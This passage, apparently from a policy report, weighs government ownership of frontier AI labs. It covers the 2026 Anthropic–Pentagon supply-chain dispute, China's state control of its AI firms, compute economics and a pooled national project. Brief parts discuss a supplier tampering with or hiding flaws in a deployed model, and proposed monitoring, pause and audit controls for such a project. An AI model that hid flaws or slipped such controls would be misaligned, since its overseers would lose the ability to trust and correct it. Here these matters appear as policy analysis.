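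Rivals can also reach the same capability without copying anything. According to RAND, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model whose training compute costs $1 billion today would need only $125 million of compute in two years. If a rival is six months behind, even perfect security keeps a capability exclusive for only six months. That time is valuable if defenders use it to fix their software, as the Glasswing partners could.

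Even if the US government owned every American lab, it couldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing the weights of an equally capable model, and no one could undo the publication. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which the company had offered only to approved researchers, leaked online. Meta had no way to delete the copies that spread to other people's computers. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 in June 2026 because customers used it through the company's own service.

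## Who decides on military and strategic use

Armies and intelligence agencies buy AI from private companies. A company that sets the rules for using its model can therefore limit what a government does in a war. Some supporters of public control object to this power even if the model is safe, well guarded and good for the economy.

### The sovereignty argument

Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI is becoming a main source of national power.
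2. In a democracy, the elected government must control the main sources of national power.
3. Nobody elected the executives of AI companies.
4. So those executives may not hold a veto over how the government uses AI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared powerful AI to nuclear weapons. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied in *Anthropic and Alignment* (March 2026) that if the comparison is right, the US government can't tolerate a private company deciding how to use the technology. TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), an interview summary, adds the argument that Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms would set a precedent for control by executives rather than by democratic processes.

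Thompson called this a description of how states behave, not a recommendation. A prediction that a government will seize something is no reason to think it should.

The second premise may mean only that the government must decide how its own forces use a technology. The US Air Force does this with the F-35 fighter, although a private company, Lockheed Martin, builds the plane and supplies its parts and software. The premise may also be read more strongly, to mean that the government must also decide who may develop the technology and what they build next. The weaker reading is enough to support the conclusion about vetoes, but the case for public ownership needs the stronger one.

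The third premise also applies to many officials. Voters didn't elect Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, though he answers to a president they did elect. They also elected Congress, which could pass a law permitting or forbidding autonomous weapons. A company that opposes one department is therefore not quite opposing the voters.

The economics writer Noah Smith accepted much of Thompson's reasoning about state power, but asked why, if AI is a weapon, the government doesn't regulate it like one. Governments license arms makers and forbid some sales without owning the factories, so this reasoning supports heavy regulation at least as well as it supports ownership.

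Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, called the broadest version of the government's order against Anthropic "almost surely illegal" and a "psychotic power grab", according to *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Someone can accept all of Thompson's premises and still agree with Ball, because a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from another supplier.

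### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin notes that the Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

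In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic said that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

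Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

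The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company that does business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the future of the armed forces.

The formal letters reached Anthropic on March 4. They invoked two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On March 26, Judge Lin blocked the president's and Hegseth's orders, along with the supply chain risk designation under the older law, while the case continued. But the injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

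On April 8 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the label under the other law, from 2018. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. They did not decide at that stage whether the label was lawful.

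Lin gave final judgment on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also found it contradictory that, days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which would have meant that the company was "essential to national security rather than a threat to it". On March 4, the day the letters arrived, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Michael had also written the four-page memo that justified the label.

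That memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government didn't dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one, and upheld the label under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes much of the opinion. The courts disagreed partly because the two laws define the risk differently.

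| | Older law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Early ruling | Label blocked, March 26 | Label left in force, April 8 |
| Main ruling | Label struck down, August 27 | Label upheld, September 25 |

Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought officials had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the majority in Washington thought the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term. Lin's reading fits the memo better, since Michael wrote that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner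 through the press".

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). At the start of December 2026, one of the two labels on Anthropic had been struck down and the other was still in force.

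### Control through contracts and control through ownership

Anthropic's "veto" over military use was weaker than the word suggests, because its limits were only written terms and it couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic might have learned of it from news reports. It couldn't have stopped the weapon, but it could then have sued or refused to supply the next model.

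The Pentagon's complaint about emergencies was stronger. Michael stated in court papers that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Having to call a software company during a missile attack would be a problem, but a contract can prevent it by listing the emergency exceptions in advance.

A contract is much less able to settle how the company will train its next model. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no remote "kill switch", and the majority answered that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The Pentagon will want newer versions, and Anthropic decides how those behave. An owner would have this residual control, which is the strongest support for public ownership in the dispute.

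However, the Pentagon has some protection without ownership. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new Claude model before installing it, and they can keep the old one if the new one fails. Those tests may miss a hidden flaw, but a state lab's models would be just as hard to inspect. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

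The Pentagon can also change suppliers, and a buyer with several good suppliers doesn't need to own any of them. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, as of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October.

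Suppose five labs sell equally good models and each has a 50% chance of refusing a particular military use. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is about 3%. If one lab is far ahead, the government has a 50% chance of being refused the best model for that use. The sovereignty argument is therefore much stronger when one company dominates than when several close rivals compete.

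Claude Mythos Preview was closer to the case in which one lab dominates. Lin's judgment cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using it in April, while the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic was a security risk. Although the government could do without Claude for ordinary work, it apparently wanted the model that was best at finding software flaws.

The dispute shows much less about ownership, because the government never tried to buy Anthropic or take it over. It also didn't carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether that law could force a company to remove such restrictions.

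Under public ownership, an official in Amodei's place could have accepted the clause on the first day. But Claude would have been no more reliable in an autonomous weapon, and engineers could still have refused the work or resigned. Lin's judgment mentions a brief in which 38 people who work on AI at major companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse.

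The September ruling gives the Pentagon some of the power of an owner without the expense. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. This power goes well beyond a buyer's ordinary freedom to choose another supplier. The company told Reuters, in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), that the label had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but Anthropic survived and sold shares to the public two months after the ruling. A company with less commercial revenue might have given in to the Pentagon's demands.

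### A supplier's refusal as a check

A private company that can refuse the government can refuse to help with something illegal. People who value this ability see its loss as a fault of public ownership, because the officials who want to break the law might also run the lab.

The Pentagon argues that Anthropic gave up nothing by accepting its clause, because the clause covered only lawful uses. That argument depends on the law being clear and officials always obeying it. But the officials who order an operation are usually the first to judge whether it is lawful, and a court may not examine a secret programme for years. The law can also be out of date. If it lets the government buy location data about millions of people because nobody used to have time to read it all, the same purchase becomes far more intrusive once an AI can.

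One company's refusal may achieve little if others agree. In 2006, *USA Today* reported that after the attacks of September 2001, the telephone company Qwest had refused to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records because it doubted that the request was legal. AT&T, which was much larger, supplied its records. Qwest's refusal protected its own customers but did not stop the programme.

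A company's power to refuse therefore works best as a check when there are few suppliers, which is also when the sovereignty argument is strongest. A company that is the only source of a powerful model could stop an illegal surveillance programme by refusing to take part, but it could also stop the lawful defence of an ally, and voters couldn't remove its executives for that.

Anthropic's refusal was also a limited check, because the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. It could negotiate terms beforehand, or decline to build a model for a certain purpose, but it couldn't catch an officer who broke the rules. An inspector or a court with access to the records would do that better.

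Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. Thayer saw the danger in a supplier of critical military AI keeping control over lawful uses. This distinction would preserve part of the check, since a company could still refuse a contract before signing it. But the Pentagon didn't simply let Anthropic leave. Henderson thought the 2018 law was never meant for a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions, and a company that expects punishment for doing so is less likely to speak up when it sees something illegal.

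### China's control over its AI companies

Supporters of a state project often add that the United States is competing with China, whose government can order its companies to cooperate. They suggest that a country will lose to such a rival if its own companies argue with its army for months.

China's government, however, doesn't own most of the country's leading AI developers. Alibaba and Tencent have shareholders around the world, and DeepSeek belongs mostly to its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Beijing controls them mainly through law and pressure. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. A 2017 law requires every organization to help with state intelligence work.

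The Chinese state also buys small stakes that carry special rights. In 2021, state investors took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. China's mixture of heavy regulation and minority stakes is evidence that a government can get AI companies to cooperate without owning them, provided that the companies have nowhere to appeal. An Alibaba executive who refused the Chinese army could hardly expect a judge to call the punishment illegal, as Lin did. The US government could copy this part of China's system only by weakening its own courts.

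Beijing's control can also hold Chinese companies back. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips, as part of a campaign to promote domestic chips. That may help Chinese chipmakers in the long run, but it leaves AI developers with less compute in the meantime.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in early 2025, and China about 15%. Their data covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, so the five-to-one ratio is rough.

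RAND reported that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a fifth of its rival's compute would need about 19 months of better methods to catch up. Yet Schneier and Sanders put Chinese developers only a few months behind. American companies divide their compute among rival labs and millions of customers, and Chinese labs learn from American models by distillation, which more American compute would not by itself stop.

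### Whether state ownership would extend the lead

A state project could combine the labs' compute and train a larger model than any one lab could alone. But a takeover would disrupt research, since some staff would leave and the rest would have to merge systems that weren't designed to work together.

Suppose the US leads China by six months and the labs work at half speed during the year of a takeover. If China continues at its normal pace, the lead disappears. Now suppose the merged project can double the compute in its largest training run. At RAND's rate, that doubling is worth eight months.

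| | US lead after one year |
|---|---|
| No takeover | 6 months |
| Takeover, with research at half speed | 0 months |
| Same takeover, but the largest training run doubles | 8 months |
| Same takeover and doubling, and China doubles its largest run too | 0 months |

These figures are invented, but they show what the answer depends on. In the third row, the takeover adds only two months to the lead. If the state project then improved its methods 10% more slowly than the private labs would have, it would lose those two months in less than two years. The last row is the most worrying for supporters, because China's labs also compete with one another for chips, and Beijing could respond to an American merger with one of its own.

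Better security could change the result, since China couldn't as easily steal the project's discoveries. Secrecy would do less to prevent distillation if the project kept selling its models to the public. If it stopped selling them, it would lose the revenue that now pays for much of the compute.

A lead in AI helps the armed forces only if they can use the best models. The Pentagon has excluded Claude from its systems, so part of the American lead is now unavailable to the American military. Public ownership would have avoided that dispute, and so would a compromise over two contract clauses or simply letting the contract end.

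A larger lead is not always safer. Thompson warned in the interview summarized by TBPN Digest that restricting chip sales to China could backfire. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. If China can't buy them, it has less to lose by disabling TSMC, and might prefer that to permanent inferiority in AI. A state project that openly aimed at a decisive American lead would give Beijing a similar reason to act before the project succeeded.

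## Allocating computing power, money and staff

Private companies now make most of the decisions about how to divide a limited supply of chips, electricity, money and researchers among the possible uses of AI. A government that owned the labs could, for instance, move chips from advertising to medicine, or give a single project the chips that four rival labs now use separately.

### Who pays for computing power

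In 2026 Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lasting assets. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, up to $88 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the total at up to $828 billion. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, put it at more than $720 billion without SpaceX, nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

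Profits from advertising, software and online shopping used to cover such bills easily. But in the third quarter of 2026, all five companies except Microsoft invested more than their operations brought in, and the companies are borrowing more. That gives lenders and shareholders a say in how much AI gets built. On October 30, worries about the spending helped reduce the value of the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index by more than $1 trillion.

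Contracts already settle many allocation decisions for later years. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases, according to a Bloomberg count cited in IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Nearly half of Meta's share is for data-centre leases that haven't started yet, some of which run for 30 years. A government that took over Meta's AI business would probably inherit these leases.

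The AI boom affects even people who have never used a chatbot. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's working memory, which AI servers, phones and laptops all need. When cloud companies outbid phone makers for it, phones get more expensive. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling its Crucial brand of memory to consumers so that it could supply larger customers. These effects aren't necessarily a market failure, because memory makers gain what phone buyers lose, and high prices give them a reason to build more factories.

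Electricity is a harder case, because customers share the cost of the grid. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected about 945 by 2030. PJM, which runs the grid in all or parts of 13 US states, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. Those payments rose from $2.2 billion in one annual auction to $14.7 billion in the next, and PJM's independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the new total to data centres. Households pay part of that. Charging data centres for the extra capacity they need would help households, but public ownership alone wouldn't, because a state-owned data centre would draw just as much power.

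### Larger than the Manhattan Project

Supporters of a government project often invoke the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The Congressional Research Service (2009) calculated that each cost about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in its most expensive year. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) gives comparable figures for the largest cloud companies and for two earlier investment booms. The 2026 figure below assumes a GDP of $32 trillion.

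| | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.4% |
| Telecoms and fibre-optic cables, 2000 | 1.2% |
| Largest cloud companies, 2025 | 1.4% |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | about 2.3% |
| Housing, 2005 | 6.6% |

A project as large as Apollo, relative to today's economy, would cost about $128 billion in its peak year. Amazon alone is investing more than that. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that the four largest spenders together invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than all of Apollo and the Manhattan Project cost, adjusted for inflation.

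The comparison makes the companies' spending look somewhat more impressive than it is. Their totals include data centres abroad and things like Amazon's warehouses, and they expect to sell what they build, whereas Apollo had no paying customers. Still, the comparison changes what a "Manhattan Project for AI" could mean. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* describes a project that the US government starts, that pools private chips and other resources, and whose spending on compute reaches roughly the same share of GDP as total spending on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Companies have already passed that level of spending without the government, so the state's contribution could be to pool their resources.

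The federal government would struggle to fund AI at the level private companies do. Its entire research and development budget, including defence, was $188.6 billion in 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, and the administration proposed cutting it to $153.7 billion for 2026. Matching what four companies are investing this year would take almost four times the 2025 budget. A public owner would therefore have to keep selling AI services, as the companies do, or persuade Congress to fund AI on a scale closer to that of defence, which costs about $1 trillion a year.

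### When the best price doesn't cover the cost

One standard argument for public ownership applies to natural monopolies, industries in which one supplier can serve everybody more cheaply than two could. Water is the usual example, because a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes. A frontier model resembles the pipes in one respect, because training it costs a lot but each further use costs only the chip time and electricity.

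Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, lasts a year and costs $2 per task to run. Customers would buy 800 million tasks at $2 each, and 100 million fewer for every dollar added to the price.

| Price per task | Tasks sold | Company's profit after training | Gain to users | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (running cost) | 800 million | –$1 billion | $3.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| $3.55 (break-even) | 645 million | 0 | $2.08 billion | $2.08 billion |
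| $6.00 (highest profit) | 400 million | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.4 billion |

A price of $2, the cost of running a task, is best for society because everyone who values the task at more than that can buy it. But at that price a company would never recover the $1 billion it spent on training, so no private company would build the model. A company free to set its own price would charge $6, and half of the useful tasks would not be done.

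A second company doesn't solve the problem here either. Customers will pay at most $1.6 billion above running costs, at a price of $6, but two companies would have to spend $2 billion on training, so at least one of them would lose money.

A state-owned lab could charge $2 and cover the $1 billion from taxes. Before counting the harm from those taxes, this would gain only $0.12 billion more than having a regulator hold a private company to $3.55, as in the middle row. Taxes lead people to work and invest a little less. If that costs 20 cents for every dollar raised, collecting $1 billion loses $0.2 billion of value, and the regulated private company comes out ahead. The company could close some of the $0.12 billion gap by charging businesses more and students less.

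The AI industry doesn't look like a monopoly for now. Several labs sell similar models, and Schneier and Sanders describe the best ones as basically commodities that lose their value within months. Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought essay accepts that rising training costs will reduce the number of developers but doubts that only one would survive. It argues that if AGI earns more than double what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. The second developer duplicates the training, but competition may produce enough new ideas to make up for the waste. US antitrust law also works against monopolies.

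The answer could change as costs grow. Belfield wrote in 2024 that a frontier training run cost $10 million to $100 million and, on past trends, would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. The computer cluster, he wrote, typically costs about ten times as much as the run. He compared this to particle accelerators, which outgrew the budgets of universities and then of small countries, so European states pooled their money in CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva.

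Data centres are less like natural monopolies than AI models are. Two half-sized data centres together cost roughly as much as one full-sized one, so having rival owners wastes little money. That weakens the case for the data-centre utility that Schneier and Sanders propose.

### Weights, chips and the meaning of "public good"

In May 2026 Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former International Monetary Fund economist, argued in *The Business Times* that governments should consider nationalizing AI if it is a public good. *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett*, a DBS podcast about the article, lists their four main reasons as public safety, strategic importance, fairness and a "common imperative".

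Economists call something a public good if many people can use it at once and nobody can be kept from using it, such as a lighthouse beam. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which is anything that benefits the public. Markets supply too little of these goods because people can use them without paying. Only some parts of AI fit the economists' definition.

| | Can many people use it at once? | Can the owner keep people out? |
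|---|---|---|
| Secret model weights | Yes | Yes, while security holds |
| Published model weights | Yes | No |
| Chips and electricity | No | Yes |
| Protection from an AI disaster | Yes | No |

A thousand hospitals can use copies of the same model weights without interfering with each other. But each copy needs chips to run, and a chip processing one hospital's X-rays can't process another's at the same time. Even if the weights were free to everyone, someone would have to ration the chips.

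Where AI is a public good, the argument supports public funding more than public ownership. A government could pay a private lab $1 billion to train the model in the example and publish the weights. Any cloud company could then run it, and competition would push the price down to about $2 without the state owning any data centres. Governments already support basic science through similar grants to private universities. This method is unsuitable for dangerous models, because nobody can recall published weights. For those models, the public good is protection from them, which a government can provide through rules as well as through ownership.

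Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, replied to Baig and Annett by dividing the industry into layers. Khanna thought their argument was strongest for frontier models, which can do the most harm, and weakest for the thousands of companies that build products on them, where competition and trial and error matter most. Khanna saw chips, power and data centres as a problem of supply chains and allocation. Even for frontier models, Khanna expected a government's AI to be safer but less capable and slower to arrive.

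### What a planner would have to know

A government that owned the chips would have to decide who gets them. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner can allocate resources well, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it concerns particular times and places. Market prices combine this knowledge. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without needing to know what caused the shortage.

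Suppose a public agency has 100 units of compute and gives 50 each to a weather service and a drug laboratory. The laboratory gets $1 million of value from each of its last 20 units, but the weather service would get $4 million from each. Moving those units would create another $60 million of value. The agency can't see this, because compute is free and both applicants say they urgently need more. If it charged $2 million a unit, the laboratory would return 20 units and the weather service would take them.

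The chips need not be private to avoid the problems of a committee giving compute away, since a public agency can also sell or auction it. Private labs also do a good deal of planning. When executives at OpenAI divide chips between research teams, no market sets the price. Market prices also give weight only to people with money. A laboratory working on a disease of the very poor may have an excellent use for the chips but be unable to outbid an advertising company, so some public supply at low prices makes sense for such cases.

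Deciding how many chips to buy next year is harder than dividing up the existing ones. Somebody has to estimate what AI will be worth, and spending based on a bad estimate has to end at some point. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied why state companies in socialist economies kept asking for more materials and labour despite widespread shortages. He attributed this to the soft budget constraint, in which managers who expect a bailout have little reason to economize, so their demands have almost no limit.

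A government can end up paying more for a model than it is worth, even when it behaves sensibly at each step. Suppose a public lab promises to build a model worth $10 billion for $8 billion. After spending the $8 billion, it reports that it needs another $6 billion. The government can now pay $6 billion for something worth $10 billion or get nothing, so it pays. The model ends up costing $14 billion, and managers who expect the government to pay will start with a low estimate.

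Private ownership only partly protects against overspending. A private company builds the F-35 fighter with government money, and Belfield, who suggested the programme as a model for a joint AI project, noted that it was notorious for running late and over budget. AI companies may also come to expect government bailouts. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a downturn among the tech giants could spread through the whole economy, which is the usual reason for bailing a company out.

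Schneier and Sanders would end the labs' "dueling training runs" and limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public rather than the judgement of investors. That could save a lot of electricity. But Congress would have to judge the benefit of a $10 billion training run, and the people who know most about it would be the ones asking for the money. A fixed budget for several years, with the publicly funded lab free to earn the rest from customers, would at least make the limit harder to change.

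### The public computers that already exist

Governments already own some large computers. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Energy Department to link the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories into one platform for AI-assisted research. The largest machine announced for the department, Solstice, is being built with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago and is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By comparison, xAI's Colossus data centre already had about 200,000 AI chips in early 2025.

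University researchers can apply for free computing time through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. The US National Science Foundation has run it as a pilot since January 2024, with equipment from agencies and companies. A federal task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for a full version, or about $430 million a year, which is less than Amazon invests in a day.

In September 2025 two Swiss public universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model they had trained themselves, and published its weights, training data and code. It was well behind the best commercial models, but researchers who need to see exactly what a model learned from may care more about its openness.

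Governments and universities have a shrinking share of the world's AI computing power. Pilz and colleagues estimated that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance worldwide rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. A public programme of today's size can fund research that no company would, but it can't compete with companies to develop the most advanced AI.

In September 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, proposed that the US government build its own supply of AI, from chips to applications, and regulate private AI like a public utility. Glenn Lockwood, who has worked on supercomputers for both government and industry, criticized the proposal in a blog post, *A critique of the call for public AI*. He objected most to the idea that the government could hire leading experts simply by spending more.

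Lockwood thought there was no such thing as "more affordable mission-driven staff" in AI, and that people would keep leaving government until it offered competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers.

Lockwood also complained that the plan ignored what already works. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation have spent decades building national computing systems through contractors such as IBM and HPE, and much of the software behind commercial AI is open for anyone to use, including the government. A fully public version would spend most of its money duplicating data centres that companies have already built. Lockwood rejected the comparison with utilities because a water company can't move away from its customers, while AI developers face faster competitors abroad. Lockwood's piece is a practitioner's blog post, not a study, and it is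 stronger on hiring and contracting than on whether the public should accept private control.

### One project with everybody's chips

Pooling compute is the one thing that only a central project can do. If four companies have 25 units of compute each, none of them can do a training run larger than 25 units, but a single project with all of it could do one of 100. At RAND's rate, better methods double what a given amount of compute can achieve every eight months, so four times the compute is equivalent to about 16 months of such progress.

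The project would not get the full benefit, because those chips also serve customers and are in different places. A run of 100 units would mean switching off the products that pay for the chips. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread out. At that rate, 100 scattered units would do the work of only 43 to 59, though the result may not hold for a large model.

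The bigger loss could be in ideas. Suppose each company tries a different new training method, and each method has an independent 30% chance of working.

| | Largest training run | Chance that at least one method works | Compute that can use it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, one method each | 25 | 76% | 25 for each company that succeeds |
| One project, one method | 100 | 30% | 100 |
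| One project, four teams with a method each | 100 | 76% | 100 |

In theory, a single project with four rival teams outperforms every other arrangement, because it can use a discovery on all its chips at once. But keeping four separate teams is difficult. A manager who believes in one method will be tempted to move everyone to it, and a team whose idea the manager rejects can't find another investor.

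Davidson and Hadshar expected pooled compute to speed up American development, and bureaucracy and lost innovation to slow it down, but they couldn't say which effect was larger. Faster development might even be safer, because a longer lead over China would let the US slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might centralize its own development too, or blockade Taiwan to slow the American project. And if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, its leaders would find it politically harder to pause, however long their lead.

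Davidson and Hadshar also argued that people outside a centralized project could lose access to the best models, because a monopoly can keep them to itself, whereas competition pushes companies to sell better models sooner and at lower prices. To limit this, the project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with many private companies that would adapt them and sell access. Their best guess, which they called very uncertain, was that centralizing would do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power. They thought how well a project was designed mattered more than whether there was one project or several.

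Belfield ranked a private project, a national one and a US-led project with allies on seven criteria, with 1 as the best.

| | Private | National | US-led with allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people accept it as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: tests thoroughly before use | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
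| Not prone to misuse by whoever runs it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranking gives little support to a purely national takeover. The allied project ranks first on every criterion except security and feasibility, and the private and national projects tie if all seven criteria count equally. Adding up ranks is crude, though, and someone who cares more about preventing theft than avoiding war would still choose the national project.

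Barnett and Scher's low misuse rating for a national project only seems to contradict Belfield, because they had terrorists and other outsiders in mind, while Belfield was thinking of a government that turns AI against its own democracy. Barnett and Scher agree with Belfield about the risk of war, which they rated as high with a national project and medium under light rules.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) took no position on whether a government should start such a project, but proposed ways to make one safer. Staff would report a model's abilities at regular intervals, whenever it showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew by a set factor. The companies' own safety rules called for new tests when effective compute grew by a factor of two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic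 and six at Google DeepMind.

Urgent warnings would go directly to top leaders, through a channel like the one US intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve training new models. Internal auditors and a separate risk team would check the work.

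One group would follow foreign AI projects and plan for crises such as a stolen model, and another would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI. The board would also cap the share of research done by AI systems. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested giving each approach to AI safety its own team, since nobody knows which will work. Separate teams would preserve some of the variety that might be lost in a merger.

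The board would help stop spending on projects that aren't working, a job that investors and rivals do now. It would probably be better than investors at spotting danger and worse at spotting waste, because its members wouldn't lose any money.

### Paying researchers under government rules

Schneier and Sanders would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service, and staff who objected could work elsewhere. In 2025 the top salary on the federal government's main pay scale was $195,200. That June, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, more than 500 years' pay at the top federal rate.

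Few researchers get such offers, but low pay could still cost a public lab more than it saves. A lab might employ 2,000 researchers at an average of $2 million a year and spend $100 billion a year on compute. Cutting average pay to $200,000 would save $3.6 billion a year. But if the best researchers left and the others used the compute 5% less effectively, the lab would waste $5 billion a year.

A government can own a laboratory without putting its staff on the civil service pay scale. The US Energy Department owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, but a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs it and employs the scientists. An AI lab could work the same way, although Congress might object to million-dollar salaries paid from taxes.

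Some researchers would accept lower pay in return for a public mission, or for the chance to work with more chips than any company could give them. But strict security could deter them. Belfield expected conditions such as cramped, windowless rooms and a ban on personal phones to hurt recruitment.

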